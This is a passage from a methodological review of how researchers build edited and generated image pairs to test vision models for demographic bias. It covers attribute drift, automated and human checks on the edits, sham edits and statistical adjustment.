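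The same thing could happen in a test of skin tone if an experimenter kept only the pairs whose overall brightness hardly changes, to exclude changes in lighting. Darker skin slightly lowers the overall brightness, so the filter would tend to keep edits that also brighten the background, which would increase drift. A subject model that responds to bright backgrounds would then seem to respond to skin tone.

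### Whether gender can change by itself

All these calculations treat the tie as drift. That is uncontroversial when the target attribute is glasses, but researchers disagree about whether attributes such as gender or race can change while everything else stays the same.

Some studies treat such attributes as separable. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) tests how profile pictures affect people's choice between fundraising campaigns, using pairs of generated faces it describes as "identical except for a single feature". The features include "Smile" and "Male". On this view, the link between such attributes is an error that a better generator would avoid.

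Other researchers want an edit to include the consequences of the change. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) give the example that if age affects hair colour, a picture of the same person at a younger age should have less grey hair, and keeping the grey would answer a different question. Their method uses a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which, to update the attributes that depend on the changed one and leave the rest alone. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) applies this approach to gender as well as age, and argues that editing methods that don't account for these relations can produce unrealistic pictures.

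If wearing a tie counts as a consequence of being a man, some of the measured 0.10 is part of the effect of gender. But the editor's rate of 40% may not match the rate in the relevant population. If 10% of the men in that population wear ties and none of the women do, ties should contribute 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the measured contribution is four times too large.

This approach also depends on knowing the right graph. Dash and colleagues assume that they know it and estimate the strength of each relation from data, but acknowledge that two causal models can fit the same data and still imply different edited pictures. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) accepts that the correct edit sometimes cannot be determined, and in those cases aims for pictures that are at least consistent with the assumed causal relations. An ordinary generator contains no such graph. Denton and colleagues warn that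 when their GAN changes hair colour along with age, it has learned only that the two go together, so we cannot conclude from the change that either causes the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject a premise of both approaches. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that changing one causal pathway doesn't alter the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social status doesn't work this way, because many of its supposed effects are part of what gives the category its social meaning. If dress and hair are among those effects, removing every such difference from a pair of portraits leaves a comparison of face shapes instead of isolating the effect of gender. Dafoe and colleagues reach a related conclusion about race. They find it hard to imagine any process that would assign race independently of a person's background,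 and suggest instead studying the effect of a cue that signals race.

Their suggestion suits vision models, which receive only the visible cues. An experimenter can test a tie, a hairstyle and a face shape separately or together, without deciding which of them constitute gender. In the first example, such tests would show that the model responds to ties but not to men's faces. The model would still give men higher scores on average wherever they wear ties more often than women, so the tests would not show that it treats men and women alike.

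A brighter background or smoother grain isn't part of being a man under any of these views, so an editor that adds either when it changes a person's gender has biased the test.

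## Automated checks on an image and its control

An experimenter can estimate two quantities in the bias formula, the compliance rate *q* and the average change *d*ₖ in each non-target attribute, without running the subject model. A test may have thousands of pairs, too many to inspect by eye, so most studies rely on programs. Some programs measure where the picture changed, and others try to identify what changed. An experimenter can also test the editor separately, on pictures that it should leave unchanged.

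### Where the picture changed

In EDCT-Bench, Ding and colleagues check the location of every change before the edited picture goes to the subject model. Take an edit that replaces the seagulls in a photograph with pigeons. The check, or gate, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and extracts the type of edit (add, modify or remove) and the target object, here the seagulls.
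2. An object detector draws a box around the target, and a segmentation program traces its outline. For an added object they search the edited picture, because the original doesn't contain it. They widen the outline slightly and call the enclosed region the mask.
3. An alignment program matches distinctive points in the two pictures and warps the edited one to remove small shifts.
4. The gate marks a pixel as changed if its colour and the edges around it differ enough from the original, or if the local pattern of light and dark does.
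5. The gate calculates the share of changed pixels inside the mask and the share outside it.

Ding and colleagues pass a pair if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. If a pair fails, the editor tries once more, and about 20% of the failed pairs then pass. Ding and colleagues exclude pairs that fail again, so the pairs they keep may not represent the original photographs.

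The second limit is loose. If the mask covers 10% of the picture, just under 30% of the remaining 90% may change, which is almost 27% of the picture, or 2.7 times the area of the mask. The target has to change in only a tenth of the mask, or 1% of the picture. A stricter limit outside the mask would reject many good edits, because the editor redraws everything and some mismatch remains after alignment. But the gate counts all pixels equally, so a new tie or a lightened face that covers 3% of the picture can't fail a pair by itself. The alignment can also hide drift, because a warp that corrects a shifted frame may undo a real change of shape, such as a narrower jaw.

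The gate doesn't check what appeared inside the mask. In one test, the editor was instructed to replace an oval rugby ball with a round football. The subject model still answered "rugby" and cited the oval ball, and Ding and colleagues counted this as a failure. If the editor had recoloured the ball but left it oval, the pair could have passed the gate, and a correct answer of "rugby" would have counted as a failure. The language model that scores the answers wouldn't catch this error, because it receives only text and is prompted to assume that the editor carried out every instruction.

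Two people judged whether 128 of the edits were valid. The gate agreed with the first on 115 edits (89.8%) and with the second on 122 (95.3%), while the two people agreed on 111 (86.7%). If all the judgements were yes or no, these counts imply that the gate disagreed with both people on exactly one edit.

The comparison supports the validity of the edits that passed the gate, but it doesn't show how often the gate catches a bad edit, because most of the 128 edits were good. The annotators scored the subject model's responses only for edits they considered valid, and they scored 100 and 112 of them. A gate that passed every edit unchecked would therefore have agreed with them at least 78% and 88% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't report how many edits the gate rejected, and the published counts are consistent with it rejecting none.

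### What changed

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used an early and influential filter based on CLIP. They generated a caption for each ImageNet photograph, had a language model change one element of the caption, and edited the photograph with Stable Diffusion to match. For a stimulus *s* and control *c* with captions *p*ₛ and *p*꜀, the filter uses the directional similarity

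cos[ *E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*), *T*(*p*ₛ) − *T*(*p*꜀) ]

where *E* and *T* are CLIP's vectors for images and texts. A value of 1 means that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. Prabhu and colleagues tried several editor settings for each picture and applied a threshold to this measure. They also required the new picture to match the new caption better than the old one.

A separate filter checked only the captions and discarded any new caption whose changed words were too close in meaning to the photograph's label, since such an edit could change the correct answer. In a hand-checked sample of 500 captions, it discarded 98.4% of those it should have. One caption it missed changed a typewriter into a painting in a picture labelled "space bar".

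Fifteen people then rated 50 of the edited pictures. On scales from 1 to 5, the edits averaged 3.7 for making the requested change and 4.5 for making only relevant changes. Some unrequested changes had still passed the filters. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues checked all 781 pictures for similar problems and removed 8 more.

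Directional similarity can even be higher for an edit with this kind of spillover than for a clean one. Suppose that replacing "woman" with "lifeguard" moves CLIP's text vector by 0.8 along a "lifeguard" axis and 0.6 along a perpendicular "male" axis. An edit that adds only the lifeguard's clothing moves the image vector along the first axis, which gives a similarity of 0.8. An edit that also makes the person look male can reach 1.0. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the clean edit and keep the one with drift. The numbers are invented, but this can happen wherever CLIP associates the two attributes.

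Attribute detectors avoid this problem by checking attributes one at a time. Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, set three requirements for an edited face. It must be undistorted and show the same person (validity), it must have the requested attribute (correctness), and no other listed attribute may change (specificity). Specificity means that, for every attribute *j* except the target, the detector *h*ⱼ gives the same result for both images, so *h*ⱼ(*s*) = *h*ⱼ(*c*).

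One study generated 4,800 faces and applied 19 edits to each, such as adding glasses, a goatee or red hair, which gave 91,200 edited faces. A classifier removed distorted faces. An age estimator then compared the ages of each original face and its edited version, and the vision-language model GPT-4o checked the other attributes. Edits to age had to change the estimated age by at least 10 years, while other edits had to keep the change under 10 years. Only 15,542 of the edited faces (17%) passed.

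The filter would have kept even fewer if Ramesh and colleagues had strictly required each edit to change only its target attribute. They allowed some attributes to change together because a face mask hides a moustache and red lipstick may count as heavy make-up. For these edits, the filter can't separate the target attribute from the one that changes with it. It also can't detect changes to anything not on its attribute list, such as skin tone, lighting and face shape. The pipeline had no automatic check that edits preserved the person's identity.

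People then examined 751 of the pairs that had passed. They approved 564, or 75%, even though one annotator's approval was enough and pairs that failed the attribute questions went through a second round. At least a quarter of the pairs the program accepted therefore had a problem that people noticed.

The errors also differed between groups. For thick beards, people approved 17 of 20 pairs showing men and 6 of 20 showing women. They approved none of the five pairs showing East Asian women. Ramesh and colleagues write that they excluded combinations with approval below 50% from their test of Instagram's image-recognition model. Yet the published results include thick beards on East Asian women, the group with the largest rise in the model's "beard" score (0.69).

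A vision-language model such as GPT-4o can check almost any attribute without special training, whereas a conventional classifier needs labelled examples of each one. The vision-language model's answers still need to be calibrated against human answers, as the portrait audit by Seo and colleagues showed.

### When the checker shares a blind spot

A check is circular if it relies on the same associations as the model that made the image or the model being tested. *LANCE* uses CLIP as a checker, but CLIP's text encoder is also part of Stable Diffusion, so both models may associate the same visual features with "lifeguard". CLIP was also one of the four models tested, so the filter could remove images that CLIP gets wrong before CLIP is tested on them, which would hide some of its errors.

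Attribute classifiers can have the same weakness. The smiling classifier that Denton and colleagues tested was more likely to label a face as smiling when the face looked feminine. If an experimenter used it to check smile edits, an edit could pass if it made the face more feminine but left the mouth unchanged.

Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers passes 20% of failed edits. If their errors are independent, only 4% of failed edits pass both. If both checkers learned the same shortcut from similar photographs, up to 20% can pass both, and their agreement gives false confidence.

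The circularity is clearest in a benchmark for segmentation models, which assign every pixel of a picture to a class such as "bus" or "cat". In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edit photographs by changing the colour or material of objects, shrinking or moving objects, and changing the weather or style of the whole scene. For colour and material edits, they reuse the photograph's original pixel labels, so the edited object has to keep its outline. Existing editing tools often changed details around the object too, which the researchers call "edits leakage".

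Yin and colleagues first filter whole pictures with CLIP, using directional similarity and two simpler comparisons. Then they run a surrogate, a segmentation model trained on real photographs, on each edited picture. The surrogate's loss at a pixel is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class. They remove a pixel from the evaluation if its loss is more than twice or less than half the average loss for the pixel's correct class in real photographs.

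Suppose the average loss for "bus" is 0.4. The rule keeps pixels with a loss between 0.2 and 0.8, which means that the surrogate gave the correct class a probability between 45% and 82%. It discards pixels with a higher loss, whether the editor drew nonsense there or a convincing wooden bus that segmentation models fail to recognise, which is what the benchmark should measure. It also discards very easy pixels, so it could make the subject models look either better or worse than they are.

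Yin and colleagues recognise part of the problem and chose a wide margin because informative edits also cause high losses. They also cleaned the dataset by hand and excluded pictures of people and animals facing the camera, because the editor often distorted their faces. Some edits may still change more than the intended attribute, as when changing an object's material to wood also turns it brown. In their tests, colour edits alone had a much smaller effect than material edits, so the colour change probably explains little of the drop they attribute to material.

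An experimenter can reduce circularity by training the checker on data in which the attributes are uncorrelated. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) resample photographs so that each attribute is independent of the others. For beards and gender, the same proportion of men and women in the training data would have beards. The method requires photographs of every combination, and the rare combinations are often the ones the editor also fails on.

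### Testing the editor itself

Monteiro and colleagues also propose three measures for the editor, derived from properties that hold in any causal model. They treat the editor as a function *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*\*) that takes a picture *x*, its current attributes *a* and the desired attributes *a*\*, and returns an edited picture.

**Composition** measures what happens when nothing should change. The editor receives the present attributes as the desired ones, and the error is the distance *d* between the original and the result:

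composition error = *d*( *x*, *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*) )

Monteiro and colleagues repeat this null edit several times, each time on the previous output. Smoothing too slight to see after one pass accumulates, so the kind of damage the editor does becomes visible.

**Effectiveness** measures compliance. A classifier or another program, which they call a pseudo-oracle, reads the target attribute from the edited picture and compares it with the requested value:

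effectiveness error = *d*( *P*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *a*\*)), *a*\* )

*P* is the pseudo-oracle's reading, and both terms refer only to the target attribute. Monteiro and colleagues warn that the pseudo-oracle may rely on shortcuts when attributes are correlated in its training data, which is the circularity described above. The AUROC scores from Xia and colleagues are a measure of this type.

**Reversibility** measures whether the editor can undo its own change. It edits the picture, edits the result back, and compares the final picture with the original:

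reversibility error = *d*( *x*, *f*( *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*\*), *a*\*, *a* ) )

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies the same three measures to diffusion models and uses the absolute difference between pixels as the distance for composition and reversibility.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returned the original would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. The two measures therefore mean little without a measure of effectiveness. Composition also can't detect changes that occur only during real edits, because it tests a null edit. For example, an editor could reproduce every portrait of a woman exactly under a null edit and still add a tie whenever it turns her into a man.

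A reversibility check can also miss the tie. If the editor adds a tie when making the edit and removes it when reversing the edit, the final picture matches the original and the error is zero. But a high error doesn't always indicate a fault. After the editor removes a beard, the clean-shaven picture may not show what shape the beard was, so even a perfect editor would have to guess when putting it back. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to know whether a real change is reversible in this sense.

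*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter tests, which check that the result doesn't depend on whether edits are made in sequence or together. For example, adding glasses and then a hat should give the same picture as adding both at once. If the pictures differ, at least one of them has drifted, but matching pictures may both contain the same unintended change, such as an added tie.

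All of these comparisons depend on which distance measure is used. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adding a tie that covers 2% of the picture and changes those pixels by 0.5 gives an average difference of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives the same value. A viewer would notice only the tie, but the subject model may respond to either change.

### Sham edits

A sham edit sends the photograph through the editor without changing the target attribute, which applies the composition test to the experiment itself. If the subject model's output differs between the photograph and the sham edit, the difference comes from the editor's trace or from drift that occurs even when no change is requested.

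Both Prabhu et al. and Yin et al. used reconstructed photographs as such a control. The first four rows of the table, from *LANCE*, show classification accuracy. The segmentation rows show mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Pascal-EA and COCO-EA are Yin et al.'s two benchmarks.

| Subject model | Photographs | Sham edits | Real edits |
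|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |
| 13 segmentation models, Pascal-EA, colour edits | 84.4% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| 13 segmentation models, COCO-EA, colour edits | 44.6% | 43.9% | 41.9% |
| X-Decoder (one of the 13), Pascal-EA, colour edits | 89.8% | 87.2% | 85.9% |

In *LANCE*, the sham edits barely changed accuracy, so the image-processing step alone can't explain the drop of 4 to 8 points. However, accuracy could stay the same even if the sham edits changed individual results, for example if a classifier got ten pictures right that it had previously got wrong, and ten others wrong that it had previously got right. Comparing the scores picture by picture would reveal this.

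Yin and colleagues call the effect of reconstruction negligible compared with the effect of the attributes. This is true of material edits, which lowered the average on Pascal-EA to 60.0%, but less true of colour edits. Colour edits lowered the average by 3.96 points compared with the original photographs, and the sham edits alone account for 1.24 of these points, or 31%. For X-Decoder, they account for 2.63 of 3.94 points, about two thirds. These shares assume that the filters left a similar mix of pictures in each set. Comparing X-Decoder's results with those on the original photographs would therefore overstate its sensitivity to colour about threefold. Yin and colleagues avoid this by using the reconstructed photographs as the baseline for their robustness scores for colour, material, weather and style.

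A sham edit may still underestimate the drift that a real edit causes. Prabhu and colleagues tune their reconstruction to reproduce the original photograph, and Yin and colleagues reconstruct from an unedited description. Both tasks are easier than a real edit, which requires something that isn't in the photograph, so the model has to redraw more and can introduce more drift.

A placebo edit would be a closer match. To test the vase detector, an experimenter could have the editor recolour the tablecloth, which redraws an area about as large as the flowers. If the detector's score changes as much as it did when the editor added flowers, the flowers probably did not cause the earlier change. This test depends on the detector ignoring tablecloths, so using several unrelated placebo edits is safer than using one.

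Neither control accounts for unintended changes that occur only when the target attribute is edited. If the editor changes the vase from clear glass to ceramic only when it adds flowers, the vase will still be clear glass in both the sham edit and the image with the recoloured tablecloth.

### Brightness, contrast and fine detail

Some drift doesn't fit any named attribute that an experimenter could list. For example, the stimuli may be slightly brighter or smoother than their controls. Simple image statistics can detect such differences, and they also avoid the circularity of using a trained model to check images meant for testing trained models.

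For a picture with *N* pixels and brightness *I*ₚ at pixel *p*, the mean brightness μ and the contrast σ are

μ = (1/*N*) Σₚ *I*ₚ

σ = √[ (1/*N*) Σₚ (*I*ₚ − μ)² ]

Spatial frequency describes how fine the detail is. A Fourier transform expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, with broad shading at low frequencies and grain at high ones. If *F*(*k*) is the strength of the pattern with frequency *k*, the share of fine detail is

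fine detail = Σ₍|*k*| > *k*₀₎ |*F*(*k*)|² / Σ₍*k* ≠ 0₎ |*F*(*k*)|²

where *k*₀ is a cut-off that the experimenter chooses. The smoothing that Nebioglu and colleagues traced to autoencoders should lower this share. Brightness also deserves attention with diffusion models. Yin and colleagues suspect that these models handle light poorly, because their generated night scenes resembled real street photographs less than those from an older GAN-based method did.

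The experimenter should average the signed differences over all pairs, because a filter that examines one pair at a time would miss a small systematic shift. Suppose the stimuli are on average 2 levels brighter than their controls, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. A shift of 2 would not stand out in any single pair. With 400 pairs, however, the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5, so the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about 1 to 3, which shows that the shift is systematic.

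Small changes in brightness and fine detail, unlike most drift, are easy to reproduce without a generator. The experimenter can add 2 levels to every pixel of the control images and run the subject model again. If the vase detector's average score rises by 0.002, brightness explains almost none of the measured effect of 0.38. If it rises by 0.1, brightness is a serious problem, and the rise is a rough estimate of its size. Blurring the controls slightly tests the effect of losing fine detail, although it won't reproduce the regular patterns that some generators leave.

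These statistics can't distinguish a tie from a scarf of the same colour and size. Averages over a whole picture can also hide local changes, such as a face that gets lighter while the background gets darker. The target attribute may also alter the statistics, as when white flowers brighten a picture of a vase. The experimenter should therefore calculate the statistics separately inside and outside the mask, because a difference outside it is more likely to be drift.

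## Human ratings and statistical adjustment

An experimenter can check whether each edit worked as intended by having people rate the image for the target attribute and for a list of non-target attributes. The experimenter can then use the ratings to decide which images to discard, identify what the remaining ones depict, and estimate how much of the measured effect comes from unrequested changes.

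### Separating the effect of gender from the effect of a tie

In the earlier doctor-score example, gender had no effect, but the measured effect was 0.10 because the editor added a tie to 40% of the images. If people rate every image for ties, the experimenter can fit the model

difference in score = *r* + *w* · (difference in tie rating) + noise

Among 1,000 pairs, the average difference is 0 for the 600 without an added tie and 0.25 for the 400 with one. The best fit is *r* = 0 for gender and *w* = 0.25 for the tie, which are the true values. With more attributes, the model has one term for each. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment.

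It works here because the editor left the tie out of 60% of the images. If the editor had added a tie to every image, *r* = 0.25 and *w* = 0 would fit as well as *r* = 0 and *w* = 0.25, and the two couldn't be separated even with perfect ratings.

The raters also have to notice the ties. If they miss half of them, the 800 pairs that they rate as having no added tie include 200 that do have one, so the average difference in this group is 200 × 0.25/800 = 0.0625. The experimenter would attribute this difference to gender, and the adjustment would have removed less than half of the bias.

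### Grids of faces with eight ratings each

Balakrishnan and colleagues used this approach to test gender classifiers on generated faces. They arranged the faces in grids called transects, each made from one random latent vector. They first moved the vector to a point where the predicted skin colour, hair length and gender were all at their boundary values. From there, they moved it along orthogonalised directions to reach every combination of two set values per attribute. This gave eight faces per grid, with lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids, for a total of 8,000 faces.

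Five people rated every face for each of eight properties: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked. This came to 520,000 ratings, including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions. The ratings cost 1.2 US cents each, about $6,200 in total, and took about 10 hours to collect. For most properties, the five ratings of a face typically had a standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale, which is less than the distance between neighbouring answers.

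Balakrishnan and colleagues used the raters' judgement of gender as the correct answer for the classifier. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man. A failed edit therefore didn't weaken the measured effect of gender or count as a classifier error.

They removed faces that looked likely to be fake, and faces whose gender, skin colour or hair length fell in a middle range. That left 5,713 faces, and removing children and teenagers to match the parliamentary portraits left 5,335. Many grids must have lost at least one face. If the first round had removed faces at random, only about 7% of the grids would still have had all eight. Because a face may no longer have its exact counterpart, the analysis compares groups of similar faces.

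The remaining faces were better balanced than three sets of photographs (CelebA-HQ, Flickr-Faces-HQ and the Pilot Parliaments portraits). In the photographs, women had much longer hair than men, and hair length varied with skin colour even among people of the same gender. Both correlations were weaker in the generated faces, which included more men with medium-length or long hair and fewer women with very long hair. Beards and make-up were still unbalanced in the generated faces.

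### Which attributes predicted the errors

The models tested were two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On a copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as did the commercial classifiers in *Gender Shades*. On the generated faces, both still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with shorter hair than on women with longer hair. Changing skin colour made no consistent difference. Error rates were at least as high as on the photographs, and the classifiers also made some errors on men, which they had not done on the photographs.

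To estimate each attribute's contribution, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *p* is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong. Each *x*ⱼ is 1 if the face has a given rated property, such as short hair, and 0 if not. There were 17 of these variables, with separate ones for short and long hair, so the effect of switching from long to short hair is the difference between their coefficients. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 2.72. That would raise a 10% error rate to about 23%, but a 1% error rate only to 2.7%.

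Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and make-up. Age also had a significant effect. The coefficients for skin colour were the smallest, and Balakrishnan and colleagues call its effect negligible. They conclude that an effect of hair length in the portraits had looked like an effect of skin colour. The portrait results would support adding darker-skinned women to the training data, while the results from generated faces would support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and teenagers.

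The coefficients measure causal effects only if the equation describes the relation between attributes and errors reasonably well, includes every relevant attribute, and includes no attribute that results from the one under study. If changing a face from male to female also adds make-up, for instance, adjusting for make-up removes part of the change being studied.

The experiment doesn't fully meet the first condition. Short hair should make a classifier more likely to mistake a woman for a man, but less likely to mistake a man for a woman. A single coefficient for short hair can't represent both effects, and because most errors were on women, it mainly reflects the effect on women. The coefficient for beards has the same problem. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption of independent effects is false. Predicting the classifier's "male" score instead of its errors would have avoided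 these opposing effects, because short hair should push that score in the same direction for everyone.

Hair length made almost no difference to the classifier's errors on men, but this may be due to drift. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the beard may have kept the classifier from mistaking him for a woman.

The measured gender gap also depends on the cut-off between "male" and "female". At the usual value of 0.5, most errors were on women, but total errors were lowest at 0.8. The classifiers were trained on equal numbers of men and women, so their scores may have shifted towards "male" on generated faces, which would inflate the gender gap at 0.5.

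The result for skin colour is also less certain than the small coefficients suggest. The generator tended to add earrings when it changed a darker-skinned man into a woman. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, which could have hidden an effect of skin colour. The regression couldn't adjust for earrings because they weren't rated.

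The recolouring experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues supports the result, but their classifiers trained on images without hair still did worse on darker-skinned women. Both findings can be true if the remaining gap comes from face shape or make-up instead of skin colour. A classifier could then do worse on darker-skinned women even if changing only their skin colour made no difference.

### Deciding whether two generated faces show the same person

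Face recognition adds a further difficulty. When the generator ages a face or turns the head, the result is supposed to show the same person, but a generated face doesn't belong to anyone, so there is no identity record to check. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) used people's judgements instead.

They generated 1,000 starting faces with EG3D, a GAN with direct control over head pose, and narrowed them to 100 that looked realistic and differed clearly from each other. From each one, they made six prototypes, with one man and one woman of each apparent race (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied each prototype's pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time. This gave 10,200 faces, which they combined into 48,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 were meant to show the same person, and 36,000 were meant to show different people of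 the same race and gender.

Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"). The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. A pair counted as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less. Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 gave the same overall results.

The answers for a typical pair had a standard deviation of about 0.3, close to the value of about 0.35 that random choices among the five options would produce. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as good consistency. Averaging several answers makes the labels more reliable than any one person's judgement, but labels close to the cut-off remain doubtful.

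A further 123,000 ratings covered single images, bringing the total to 555,000. People rated skin type, gender, expression, age and how fake a face looked, but not pose or lighting, which the researchers considered precise enough already. Age and expression ratings followed the intended changes in all six groups, and identity ratings didn't differ significantly between groups. This is reasonable evidence that the main edits worked about equally well across the groups.

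The evidence on spillover is weaker. Nine ratings of all five attributes for 10,200 faces would require 459,000 ratings, almost four times as many as the researchers collected. Most faces therefore can't have a full set, so the researchers can't rule out, for example, that ageing a face sometimes changed its apparent skin tone. Unlike the transects experiment, this study also made no statistical adjustment for remaining differences.

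### Recognition errors and the people who supplied the labels

Liang and colleagues tested three public face-recognition models. They measured the false non-match rate (the share of same-person pairs a model rejects) and the false match rate (the share of different-person pairs it accepts). All three models made the fewest errors on White faces. One model did much worse on Black women when pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Pose and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did.

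The number of pairs suggests that these error rates are too low. Each prototype has 20 same-person pairs but only 16 variations to pair it with, so some pairs must be repeats or match an image with itself. Self-matches seem more likely, because the published results include pairs with no change of pose. A model can hardly fail on a self-match. These pairs wouldn't by themselves create a racial gap, because every group has the same number of them.

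Rater errors could create a difference in measured error rates between demographic groups. People are generally better at telling apart faces from their own group, and the researchers couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. Each group has 2,000 same-person pairs and 6,000 different-person pairs. If raters mistook 3% of one group's different-person pairs for the same person, they would mislabel 180 pairs as matches. A perfect model would reject all 180, giving it a false non-match rate of 180/2,180, or 8.3%. Identity ratings were similar across groups, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but doesn't rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

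### Using the same faces to study CLIP

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, named these faces CausalFace and used an extended set of 18,000 to test CLIP. They scored how closely CLIP matched each picture to phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", using adjectives from established theories of how people judge others. They then subtracted the picture's score for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person", because that score was already higher for Asian women and lower for Black men.

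Smiling changed CLIP's judgements more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Black women who frowned most had the lowest competence scores of any group, and those who smiled most had the highest. The competence scores of Black women also fell more steeply with age than those of other groups.

This age pattern was much less clear in two photo collections, FairFace and UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues think differences in expression, lighting and pose obscured it there. Another possible explanation is that the generator changed something besides age when it aged Black women's faces, and CLIP responded to that change. Several summary measures of bias were similar for generated faces and photographs, but this doesn't establish that each edit changed only one attribute.

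Hausladen and colleagues relied on the earlier ratings as evidence that the edits worked equally well across groups. They described the raters as diverse because recruitment was worldwide, although Liang and colleagues had listed the raters' origins as a limitation. Hausladen and colleagues also measured the images and found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups, some of which may reflect skin colour. Nobody had rated brightness, and they left its effect on CLIP for later research.

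### How vision scientists check generated pictures

Psychologists who show generated pictures to people also need to know what the pictures convey. In validation studies, they usually check whether viewers recognise the content and find it realistic.

Campbell, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an AI-generated real-world object stimuli set*, made pictures of 200 household objects with Adobe Firefly. Forty-five younger and 45 older adults each viewed 80 of the objects, typed a name for each one and rated it for realism and familiarity. Each picture had 23 to 49 raters. Most pictures scored well on all three measures, and the age groups didn't differ significantly.

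Asking people to type a name for a picture is a stricter test of compliance than asking them to confirm that the requested object is there. Someone who types "scissors" unprompted must have recognised them, whereas a vision-language model that receives the editing instruction with the picture has been given the expected answer.

The high ratings apply to selected pictures, not Firefly's typical output. Firefly produced four candidates for each prompt, and the researchers kept at most one. For example, they rejected some pictures of scissors with misshapen handles, and the older version of Firefly often failed on electrical products. Raters saw only the silver version of each object, so 1,200 of the set's 1,400 pictures, those in the other six colours, were not rated. The published set includes the brightness and contrast of each picture, which other researchers can use for statistical adjustment.

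*Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* (Hareli and David, 2026) combines an automated check with human ratings. Hareli and David used the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev to generate 72 people who looked happy, sad or neutral and had a low, average or high body weight. If an expression-recognition program gave the intended emotion a likelihood below 95%, they edited the face until it passed.

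In Hareli and David's first study, 606 people each viewed one generated picture. They rated happiness, sadness and neutrality from 0 to 6, estimated the person's weight and age, and judged whether the picture showed a real person. Overall, Hareli and David report that people perceived the intended emotions and weights and couldn't reliably tell the pictures from photographs. But participants in the first study didn't rate any real photographs on the same scale, so a middling score for whether the person was real could mean that they would have doubted any face.

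The number of raters per picture also limits how the ratings can be used. With 606 people and 72 pictures, each picture had about eight raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average rating for one picture has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The ratings may be enough to compare conditions, with about 34 raters each, but they are imprecise for adjusting the results picture by picture.

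Hareli and David also planned to compare any link between weight and perceived age with research on real people. If the same link appears in real people, a generated person who looks older when heavier is not necessarily a fault in the picture. The apparent age difference would still be a second difference between the images in a paired test of a vision model, and the experimenter would have to adjust for it. Hareli and David's later studies added anger and kept the same characters across expressions, which avoids comparing one person's smile with another's frown. They also had people rate emotions that a face was not meant to express, which directly measures spillover.

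*Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* (2025) includes real pictures, which a realism rating needs for comparison. The study generated counterparts to photographs used in emotion research and tried to match their resolution, colours and composition. The selection favoured photographs with realistic generated counterparts, so the comparison may not hold for scenes that the generator draws badly.

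A set of images can be balanced for each item it shows but not for combinations of items. *Beyond traditional stimuli* (2026) describes 80 negative and 80 neutral generated scenes, each showing two of four things: people, animals, trees and vehicles. Each of the four appears in 40 negative and 40 neutral scenes, but people appear with a tree in 20 negative scenes and only 10 neutral ones. A vision model that responded to that combination could therefore seem to respond to negative content.

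### What ratings cannot fix

Raters miss some changes, such as the slight smoothing that many generators leave. Sham edits and measurements of brightness and fine detail are therefore still necessary, however many people rate the pictures.

Raters also have expectations about how people should look. The faces that Liang and colleagues removed for looking fake commonly included men with hairstyles typical of women. The filter removed only 2% of the pairs, so it probably changed little. But in a test of hair length, a stricter filter could discard the faces needed to separate the effect of hair from that of gender.

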